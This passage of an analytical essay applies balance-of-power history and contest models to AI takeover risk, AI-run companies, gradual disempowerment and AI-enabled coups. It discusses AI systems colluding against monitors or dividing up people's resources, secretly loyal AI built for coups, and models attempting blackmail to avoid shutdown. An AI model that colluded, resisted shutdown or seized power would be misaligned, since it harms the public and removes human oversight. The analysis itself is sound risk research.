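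Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, explain the failure to stop a conqueror as a collective goods problem. Suppose a conqueror threatens five states, and each would lose 60 units if he succeeded. Any of them can give up 20 units to send an army, which cuts his chance of success against all five by 20 percentage points. The army saves each state 12 units on average, or 60 in total, but a selfish state keeps its army at home because it would give up 20 units to save itself 12.

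Napoleon's enemies eventually learned that a separate peace with him did not last, because he kept making new demands on the states that had agreed to one. In 1812 he invaded Russia with about 600,000 men, including troops from Austria and Prussia, and lost most of them. Prussia changed sides early the next year and Austria in August. The allies agreed to retreat whenever they met Napoleon himself and to attack his marshals instead. In March 1814 the four main powers each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make peace alone, and Britain promised £5 million to help pay for the war.

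The allies had also copied France. After its defeat in 1806, Prussia opened the officer corps to commoners and later introduced conscription. By 1813 it had roughly 6% of its population under arms.

A similar coalition formed against Nazi Germany, also late. In August 1939 Stalin agreed with Hitler to divide Poland, and he supplied Germany with oil and grain until it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The United States entered the war that December, after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. Two of the three powers that did most to defeat Hitler therefore joined the war against him only after being attacked.

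### How Qin conquered its rivals

Balancing eventually failed completely in ancient China. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. For about three centuries the Chinese states behaved as Waltz would expect. An alliance stopped the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and later ambitious states also rose and fell.

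The western state of Qin began reforms in 356 BC. It set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages, so that its officials could reach individual households. It gave land to men who registered and taxed away almost everything they produced beyond subsistence. It conscripted soldiers, rewarded them with land and honours for victories, and tortured or killed those who deserted.

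In the three centuries before 356 BC, Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. From 356 BC it started 51 of 95, and it won 47 of those 51. Its victims formed an alliance against it only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. Meanwhile, the six other leading states attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars.

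Qin also cheated. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with another strong state. He did so, and Qin gave him only six *li*. In 247 BC an allied army under a single commander defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the commander's court to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. By then Qin already held about half the territory of all the states, and the others could not match it even together. It conquered the last six states between 230 and 221 BC.

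Hui argues that European conquerors were held back partly by their own methods. France and the Habsburgs, the early rivals for mastery of Europe, hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, so they were always close to bankruptcy and could rarely absorb what they won. Napoleon's France had overcome most of these weaknesses, but its innovations were so new that they alarmed everybody, whereas Qin's improved on its neighbours' methods and did not look especially threatening for decades. Qin could also turn the states it conquered into counties because they already had working bureaucracies, which many of the states Napoleon conquered lacked.

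Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Napoleon also faced Britain, which he could not reach across the sea, and Russia, which was too large to occupy. Still, the Chinese case refutes the claim that balancing always works.

### Rome, and a wider test

Rome conquered the Greek world partly because Greek states were balancing against Macedon rather than Rome. Around 201 BC, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against the king of Macedon, who was closer to them and seemed more dangerous. Rome defeated him in 197 BC, and within 30 years it had abolished the Macedonian monarchy. It then punished Rhodes, whose loyalty it doubted, by making the island of Delos a duty-free port, which ruined much of Rhodes's trade. Kaufman and colleagues point out that states may reasonably side with a stronger but more distant power against a near one, and so help the distant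 power dominate them all.

That book came from a larger project, which also produced *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). The project tested the theory outside modern Europe, which had supplied nearly all the evidence for it. Eight case studies covered, among other places, the Assyrian empire, ancient India, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia up to 1900.

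The researchers considered one state to have hegemony over another if it effectively controlled the other's foreign policy, and a system of states to be mainly hierarchical if one member dominated most of it. They counted a state as balancing only if it tried to check the state that might come to dominate the whole system, by making alliances, building up its own power or copying the leader's methods. Siding with the strongest power against a local enemy counted as "bandwagoning", the opposite of balancing. They also counted the decades that each system in a much larger set spent with one, two or more leading powers.

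*What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) describes case studies in which one state repeatedly came to dominate. A wider survey of more than 40 systems of states across 7,500 years found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. Europe was exceptional in never having had a single dominant power.

Assyria, Rome and Qin are famous because they dominated their neighbours, so the eight case studies cannot show how often this happens. The wider survey is better evidence of how often it does, though its results depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries of each system. For example, Rome dominated the Mediterranean but never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed this book and three others, and concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009)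 that only a weak version of the theory could survive them.

None of these conquerors ruled the world, and most of their empires eventually broke up. China was divided for most of the time between AD 220 and 589, so Oxford University Press goes too far in saying that it never again fell into a struggle among several states. But distance protected the rest of the world from Qin and Rome at least as much as rivals did, and it no longer protects anyone.

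### What states did together

Balancing protects great powers much better than small ones. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland between 1772 and 1795. Each wanted a share because the others were getting one, so their rivalry made things worse for the Poles.

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The 1900 figure is fairly reliable, but the 1500 figure depends mainly on whether one counts the hundreds of small territories in the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe. Tilly later estimated that Europe had between 80 and 500 units in 1490, and took 200 as a middle figure. Even starting from 200, seven out of eight had disappeared by 1900, through marriage, inheritance and purchase as well as war.

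States did the same to people who had no state. In 1500 a large part of the Earth's inhabited land, from the Arctic to the hills of Southeast Asia, was outside any state's effective control. The economic historian Philip Hoffman estimated that Europeans had conquered 84% of the globe by 1914. Today about 195 states divide nearly all inhabited land between them.

States replaced almost every other kind of political organisation, even though they fought each other throughout. This was not a takeover in the strict sense, because no single state took over and the states never acted as one group. Competition among AI systems could likewise leave people with little say, even if no AI system ever got far ahead of the rest.

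### How much a lead is worth

Economists describe fights with a contest function. If two sides have forces *x* and *y*, the chance that the first side wins is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

where *m* measures how decisive a difference in strength is. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, call contests with a low *m* noisy. As *m* falls towards zero the contest turns into a lottery, and as it rises without limit the stronger side always wins.

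| Stronger side's advantage | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as strong | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| Twice | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Ten times | 91% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Under this function, the weaker states' chances also depend on whether they unite. Suppose the strongest state has 40 units of force, five others have 12 each, and *m* is 3. The strongest has a 97% chance of beating any one of them alone, but only a 23% chance of beating all five together. If two of the five stay neutral, its chance rises to 58%.

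A lead can also grow. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that success makes further success easier, so one side will probably dominate in the long run unless *m* is fairly low. Suppose two sides divide a region's resources in the proportions given by the function, and each then turns its share into force for the next round. If one side starts 10% stronger and *m* is 3, it gets 57% of the resources in the first round, 70% in the second and 93% in the third. If *m* is 0.5, its lead shrinks every round. In this simple version, a lead grows whenever *m* is above 1.

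Defenders often have an advantage, and seas, mountains and fortresses all add to it. Jia and Skaperdas represent this advantage by giving the defender's force extra weight. If that force counts double and *m* is 1, an attacker twice as strong has only an even chance of winning. A fight becomes more decisive if the winner can use what it captures, as Qin could, or destroy the loser's ability to recover.

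A conflict also becomes more decisive if it consists of many small, separate contests, because luck averages out. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent skirmishes has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. An AI that could attack thousands of computer systems at once would rely very little on luck, although its defenders could also make thousands of repairs. Nobody knows how decisive such a conflict would be, which is what *m* measures. Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate *m* even for ordinary battles.

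### Why rivals stay close

According to Arbital, corporations face other corporations, governments and trading partners whose people think at the same speed and are at least as clever. The same is true of states, which keeps leads small and easy to lose. When France built a better army, Prussian officers could understand what it had done and copy it within a few years. Soviet physicists, helped by spies, built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

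Equal ability does not by itself prevent conquest, since Qin's people were no cleverer than the neighbours they conquered. It does let the weaker side understand what is happening and perhaps respond. Qin's rivals understood the threat by the end, but they had lost too much land and too many soldiers to stop it.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States could not dominate the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to August 1949. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, too few to destroy so large a country, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Both countries later built far more bombs and hid some in submarines so they would survive a surprise attack. A country with twice as many warheads as its enemy would still lose its cities in a war. The contest function describes such a war poorly, because both sides can lose.

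Nuclear deterrence is probably the strongest check states have ever had on each other. No two great powers have fought a large war directly against each other since the Korean War. But nuclear weapons also made it possible for states to kill a large part of humanity without any of them wanting to. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, for example, a Soviet submarine captain may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

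The peace since 1945 is only limited evidence about this risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. A risk of 0.1% a year would be almost impossible to detect in that time, but over a thousand years it would give a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that extremely powerful AI systems may well destroy humanity, partly because their goals will conflict with ours. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replied that nation-states also have goals that conflict with those of many people, yet we do not conclude from this alone that states will destroy humanity. He asked for a concrete account of how conflict would lead to destruction. He added that wanting some power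 doesn't mean wanting unlimited power. For example, a father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but he may be better off not spending his life pursuing more.

Cappelen and colleagues accepted the general point but thought states differ from AI in an important way. States are at peace largely because each can hurt the others, which requires them to be roughly comparable in power. People may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. Cappelen and colleagues were also considering a span of thousands of years, over which nation-states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

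A bargaining model developed by the political scientist James Fearon shows why comparable power matters. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 67% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each side 10. The stronger side can expect 57 from fighting and the weaker side 23, so both would do better than fighting with any settlement that gives the stronger side between 57 and 77. But if the stronger side had a 99.9% chance of winning and fighting would cost it only 0.1, it could expect 99.8 from fighting and would have no reason to leave the weaker side more than 0.2.

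Svarc's comparison with states gives little reassurance about an AI that people could not hurt. Such an AI might still choose not to destroy people because it valued them for their own sake.

Perhaps other AI systems could hurt a superintelligent AI. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that aligned AI systems, those whose goals are compatible with human ones, might restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues examined this with a simple model. Suppose any given superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them will be aligned. If they all bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones will end up with about 30% of the world's resources, which is enough for people to live on. Most people would prefer that to a 30% chance of getting everything.

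The three philosophers then listed reasons to doubt this. The AI systems might fight, it might be easy for a few hostile ones to kill everybody, and aligned systems might be weaker than the rest because making them safe takes away some of their ability. The model also assumes that some systems turn out well and others badly. If every company trains its AI in much the same way, the systems may all turn out badly, and having many of them would help very little.

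The reader of Jenner and Treutlein's post who suggested using some AI systems to watch the others thought its success would depend on whether AI systems colluded by default. They might, since they have a lot in common, especially if they are copies. But secret cooperation is hard for AI systems too. The reader noted that it is therefore unclear whether making AI systems more cooperative would make people safer.

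One of the post's authors replied that collusion would become fairly likely at some point, but that people could gradually lose control of the economy without it.

There is a little evidence on collusion. In Anthropic's program-rewriting experiments, copies of a model did not cooperate automatically, but copies of the strongest model nearly always reached a truce. A truce between AI systems would benefit people if the alternative were a destructive war, but not if the systems made peace by dividing up what belongs to people, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland.

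### How far apart the leading developers are

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were some months behind. Epoch AI estimated that this gap averaged about three months in 2025. These differences are small by the standards of states, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

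A short lead can still mean a large difference in ability. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of another, and any AI that reaches a certain level speeds up its own development tenfold. After reaching that level, the leader makes 20 months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival gets there. Arbital gives a similar example, in which extremely fast thinking magnifies a two-month lead by many orders of magnitude. With only the doubling of speed that METR estimated at Anthropic, the leader would make four months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival got the same boost.

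A state with a more capable AI can still be less powerful than its rival. If its AI were twice as productive per copy but it could run only a third as many copies, it would get less work done. It would also need money, factories and people willing to carry out the AI's plans, and the rival might already have more of all of these. Having more copies can make up for a modest difference in quality when the work divides easily. It helps less in strategy, and much less against an AI that could invent weapons its rivals did not understand.

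Rivals also have to know about a lead before they can respond to it. Everyone in Europe could see Napoleon's armies, yet the great powers needed two decades and five failed coalitions before they stayed united against him. AI companies test new models privately before releasing them, so a company could be well ahead for some time before its competitors or any government found out.

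## What happens when AI replaces the people inside firms and states

Rivals, courts and regulators restrain an organisation from outside. Its members can also refuse to do what it wants, and taxpayers or customers can stop supporting it. AI could weaken the last two restraints in every organisation at once, without any organisation getting far ahead of the rest. Every corporation and state so far has needed many people. If that need is what has kept them tolerable, the fact that none has taken over is weak evidence about organisations that could run without people.

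### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic is a useful example because it makes AI models, uses them heavily and publishes figures. In a securities filing of October 2026, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

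Writing code is only part of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic has reason to make Claude look capable because it needs investors. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, since a model may write ten lines where one would do. But even if Claude's true share in August was only half the estimate, it grew very fast in six months.

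An engineer supervising Claude can still veto its code, but may not have time to read it. Suppose someone contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and is now responsible for 4,500. If careful reading takes an hour for every 400 lines, checking everything would take more than 11 hours a day. The engineer has to skip most of it or ask another model to look for problems, in which case they can reject only what that model points out.

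Threatening to leave also gives staff less influence when AI can do their work. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 because the company could not run without them. A company whose models did most of its research could keep running after losing many more people.

### Shops run by AI

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early attempt to let an AI run a whole business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put a Claude model in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They instructed it to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and exchanged messages with customers, while people did the physical work.

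Claudius, the AI that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, lost money. Anthropic's staff talked it into giving discounts and selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer models and better tools and added shops in New York and London. This time the business made a profit, though The Decoder reported that the AI remained vulnerable to manipulation and legal errors. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until somebody told it that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Anthropic had added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this agent was also too generous to customers. An AI supervisor may be a poor check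 on an AI worker if both have the same weakness.

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Labs' newest experiment, Andon Market, a shop that opened to the public in San Francisco in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna hires the employees, decides what to stock and what to charge, and runs the shop from day to day. AI has replaced the manager but not the staff. The employees can still refuse to open the shop, but there is no human manager who might refuse the owner's orders.

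These shops are much simpler than a large company, and most of the people who tricked Claudius were colleagues playing jokes. A bank run by AI would attract professional fraudsters. Still, the office shop went from losing money to making it in only months. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Sam Altman said in late 2025 that he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company run by an AI.

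### Companies with no human members

An AI that manages a shop works for owners who can dismiss it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law may allow a company with no owners. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he noted that digital currency lets software hold money without a bank account in a person's name. He proposed giving such software a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, normally risk only what they invest.

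*Human Indignity* (2018) quotes most of the steps for putting software in control of a company. One person sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement (the company's internal rules) that commits the company to do whatever a certain piece of software decides. The person then withdraws, leaving the software in control of a company that can own property, make contracts and sue.

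It is doubtful that a founder could withdraw from an LLC and leave it running indefinitely without members. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a model law written for the American states lets an LLC without members continue for 90 days. One state allows 180 days or any other period set in the operating agreement, so a founder there could presumably make the period very long.

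In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answered critics who thought courts would find some way to block companies with no members, perhaps because judges would fear robots taking over the world. He asked how such a company differs in practice from one with thousands of members who can change its rules only by a unanimous vote. Because states generally respect the internal rules of companies formed elsewhere, a single permissive state might be enough to make these companies possible. Bayern thought only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent them.

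Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed that this was possible and was alarmed by it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises his argument that such entities would let algorithms operate beyond the effective reach of regulation. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had passed a law aimed specifically at companies formed by algorithms. Rules that make companies name the people who ultimately own them would partly address the problem, but the US Treasury exempted American companies from its version of these rules in March 2025.

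Courts have so far tended to look for the people behind the software. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California considered an organisation whose members governed it by voting through software. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that the court found the organisation could count as a general partnership, which would make each partner personally liable for its debts. Such liability helps people harmed by an organisation only if it has partners to sue, and Bayern's company would have none.

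Argentina may go further than Bayern. In May 2026 its president, Javier Milei, submitted a bill to create "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, which could have human shareholders but would not need them. Milei compared this to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credited with establishing limited liability. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because the company also conquered the Banda Islands.

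Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated, has a more cautious plan. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose day-to-day affairs an AI agent would manage. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the industry side of the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They argue that AI-run companies will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Nay had argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company alone. Patibanda-Sanchez was more doubtful. GovTech reports that she told the state's AI commission that its rules had too many "human touches" for an AI to start an LLC.

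The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would still require each AI company to have an owner. This single member, itself a Delaware company or other legal entity, would have to give the AI company enough capital and be able to shut the agent down. A committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice would approve each trial, and the programme would end after 30 months. Nobody had introduced the bill by mid-November 2026. In October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about it and warned of federal legislation. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the draft gave owners too much protection from liability.

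Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca on why limited liability may work badly for AI companies. These companies cost almost nothing to create, so the owner of a $10 million business that might cause a $10 million accident could split it into 100 AI companies with $100,000 each. If one of them then caused the accident, the owner would lose only $100,000. The companies may also all run on one model, so a single defect could make them fail on the same day, and an insurer who had assumed their accidents would be unrelated would have to pay for all of them.

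In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run and identifiable people would have to own. An A-corp could act only by using a secure digital certificate, so a court could trace every action to the company's owners. They expect AI managers to share control only with AI systems that have the same goals, because a disloyal one could spend the company's money on its own projects. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money, and the survivors would pursue coherent goals.

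Arbel and colleagues want companies to be coherent so that they respond predictably to fines. But existing companies are less dangerous than they might be partly because their staff want different things. A company without this incoherence would avoid whatever the law punished, and would also be better than today's companies at pursuing a harmful aim that the law had missed.

### Institutions that no longer need people

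Even if every company keeps a human owner, most people might lose their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. That dependence means they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

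"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that competition will push people out of decisions in firms and states. A firm that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that leaves them to faster and cheaper AI, and governments will face the same pressure from rival governments. As people earn less, they will lose influence first as workers and then as customers. Taxes on AI profits will replace taxes on wages, and machines will replace police officers who might have refused an order. Culture could also drift. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that spread among AI systems would not need human followers to survive.

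In this account, people as a whole could lose control without any AI plotting, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. People might end up rich but without influence. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

Governments could tax AI and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on state payments depend on the government for their income and have no economic leverage over it.

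Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the account leaves out resistance to AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that every feedback loop in the account makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without much of a fight. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when they rush to withdraw their money from a bank they think will fail, so they may organise against AI well before it has replaced them. But Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself.

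He is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But resistance is most effective while employers and governments still need the people who resist. A strike by drivers works if there are no driverless lorries. If people wait until most of them have lost their jobs, they will have much more reason to resist and much less power to do so.

### Income that does not come from citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI with oil. Rulers who live on oil revenue need taxpayers less, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI to lose interest in ordinary people in the same way. They expect firms to first stop hiring juniors and then replace more senior staff, up to the executives.

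Their argument assumes that AI will do most work better and more cheaply than people, and that powerful organisations invest in people mainly because it pays. Suppose a government takes half of all income in tax and could build a school for 10 units. If the school would raise its pupils' future earnings by 30, the government gets back 15, a gain of 5. If AI does most of the work and the school would raise earnings by only 4, the government gets back 2. It may still build the school, but for reasons other than money.

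The comparison with oil is imperfect because a government can seize an oil field, but the income from AI goes first to companies, some of them in other countries. A government that lived on taxes from those companies might come to depend on them instead of on its citizens. Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil fields, and it has stayed one and saved much of the money for the public. This suggests that the institutions a country has when the new income arrives matter a great deal. But Norway still needs Norwegians to do most of its work, whereas a country with sufficiently capable AI might not need its citizens to work at all.

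Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people useful, wide ownership of AI, and stronger democratic institutions. Keeping people useful may be the hardest of these, because it is difficult to name a technology that would do so once AI was better at everything. Voters in a healthy democracy could instead vote themselves a share of the income from AI. People who fear the intelligence curse reply that democracy grew out of rulers' need for workers and soldiers, and might not outlast that need.

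### Coups without soldiers

Power could also change hands suddenly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI more capable than people would let one person or a very small group seize power, including in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

Anyone planning a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The 1991 Soviet coup failed partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to remove this need. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build systems that were secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that passed every security test. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that was better than the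 best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

A plotter could benefit from replacing only some of the people a coup depends on. Suppose it needs 20 officers, each with an independent 90% chance of obeying, and fails if any refuses. Replacing some of them with machines that always obey would make the coup more likely to succeed.

| Officers still needed | Chance that all of them obey |
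|---|---|
| 20 | 12% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 2 | 81% |

Replacing half the officers nearly triples the chance of success.

The weakest assumption here is that the AI systems would always obey. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document on how the model should behave, says it should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. It explains that power grabs have historically needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this check. But copies of one model are likely to decide alike, so a thousand of them would protect the public no better than one officer who might refuse. Whoever trains the model could also train it not to refuse.

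Using AI to carry out a coup would also be risky for the plotters. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. A leader who had replaced his staff with AI would have nobody left to restrain it, and the coup might put the AI in power instead of him.

Developers who try to prevent both AI takeover and dictatorship face a conflict. An AI that accepts every order from the people in charge is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a dictator. An AI that refuses orders it judges illegitimate might stop a dictator, but people would find it harder to correct if its judgement was bad.

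### Whether owners, voters and courts could keep control

People often control organisations without working in them. Most shareholders of a large company do none of its work, yet they elect its directors. Pensioners do little paid work, but rich countries spend more on pensions than on any other cash benefit, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. Arbel and colleagues respond similarly to the fear of gradual disempowerment, arguing that even if AI systems run companies, people will still own those companies and have the vote.

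These examples are encouraging, but in all of them people enforce the rights of those who do not work. Younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. Shareholders can rely on managers because a court can fine or jail a manager who steals from them. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that legal responsibility in a corporation always leads back to identifiable people. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, though that rule does not cover LLCs.

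AI officials might enforce people's rights better than human officials do, since they could carry out court orders without taking bribes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that government by AI could bring less crime and petty corruption, but they worry that elections would continue while the real decisions passed to systems that neither voters nor politicians could understand. If voters could not tell what the government was doing, they could not punish it for doing wrong.

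The protection formal rights would give therefore depends on whether AI systems obey the law or the person who controls them. Today a minister who ignores a court has to find officials willing to ignore it too. If AI systems did the officials' work, the minister might only need to change the systems' instructions, unless someone outside his control also had to approve the change.

### Many minds in place of one

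Other writers doubt that AI will push people aside, because they expect it to join human institutions. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that the picture of a single giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

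Evans and colleagues' evidence includes experiments on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models did better on hard problems when they reasoned through a debate between different points of view, which nobody had trained them to do. Strengthening this habit made them more accurate. They also cite Woolley's research on the intelligence of groups, which other researchers have had trouble reproducing.

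They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, in mixtures that change many times a day. They compare this to a corporation or a state, which already acts in ways that no member fully controls. To keep order, they want institutions in which AI systems check one another, such as a labour department's AI that looks for discrimination in a company's hiring software. The alternative, they write, is to send business school graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading firms that use AI.

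This is a sensible proposal, and government agencies will probably need AI to keep up with companies that use it. But Evans and colleagues assume that people will remain part of these institutions and give little reason for this. They say that a courtroom works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. If that is true, AI systems could fill all the roles and the court would keep working without people, and a society of many AI systems could be as indifferent to people as a single system could.

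In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and their colleagues at Google DeepMind also expect many agents, and they see this as a danger to prepare for. They point out that most safety research assumes one system with general ability. They think general ability might first appear in groups of more limited agents whose skills complement each other, which they call the "patchwork" hypothesis. One agent might write software while another searched the law and a third handled the money. A developer could test each agent, find it harmless and still miss what the group could do.

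A group of AI agents working together would be the closest AI equivalent of a corporation, and the proposed remedies resemble those used on corporations. One proposal is that agents trade with one another in a controlled "sandbox economy", under market rules, with audits, records of each agent's reputation and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that such an economy can be more or less permeable, depending on how much its transactions affect the human economy. In a risky industry, agents might have to prove themselves in a sealed economy first. If nobody plans the agents' economy or sets its boundaries, agents will take part in the human economy.

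Agents are worth more when they can deal with real customers, so sealing the economy would cost money and firms would press for openings. Reputation is also hard to use on software. An agent with a bad record could close down and return under a new name within seconds, while a dishonest shopkeeper has to move to another town. Market rules would therefore need something like the A-corp's certificate to link each agent to a human owner whom a court could find.
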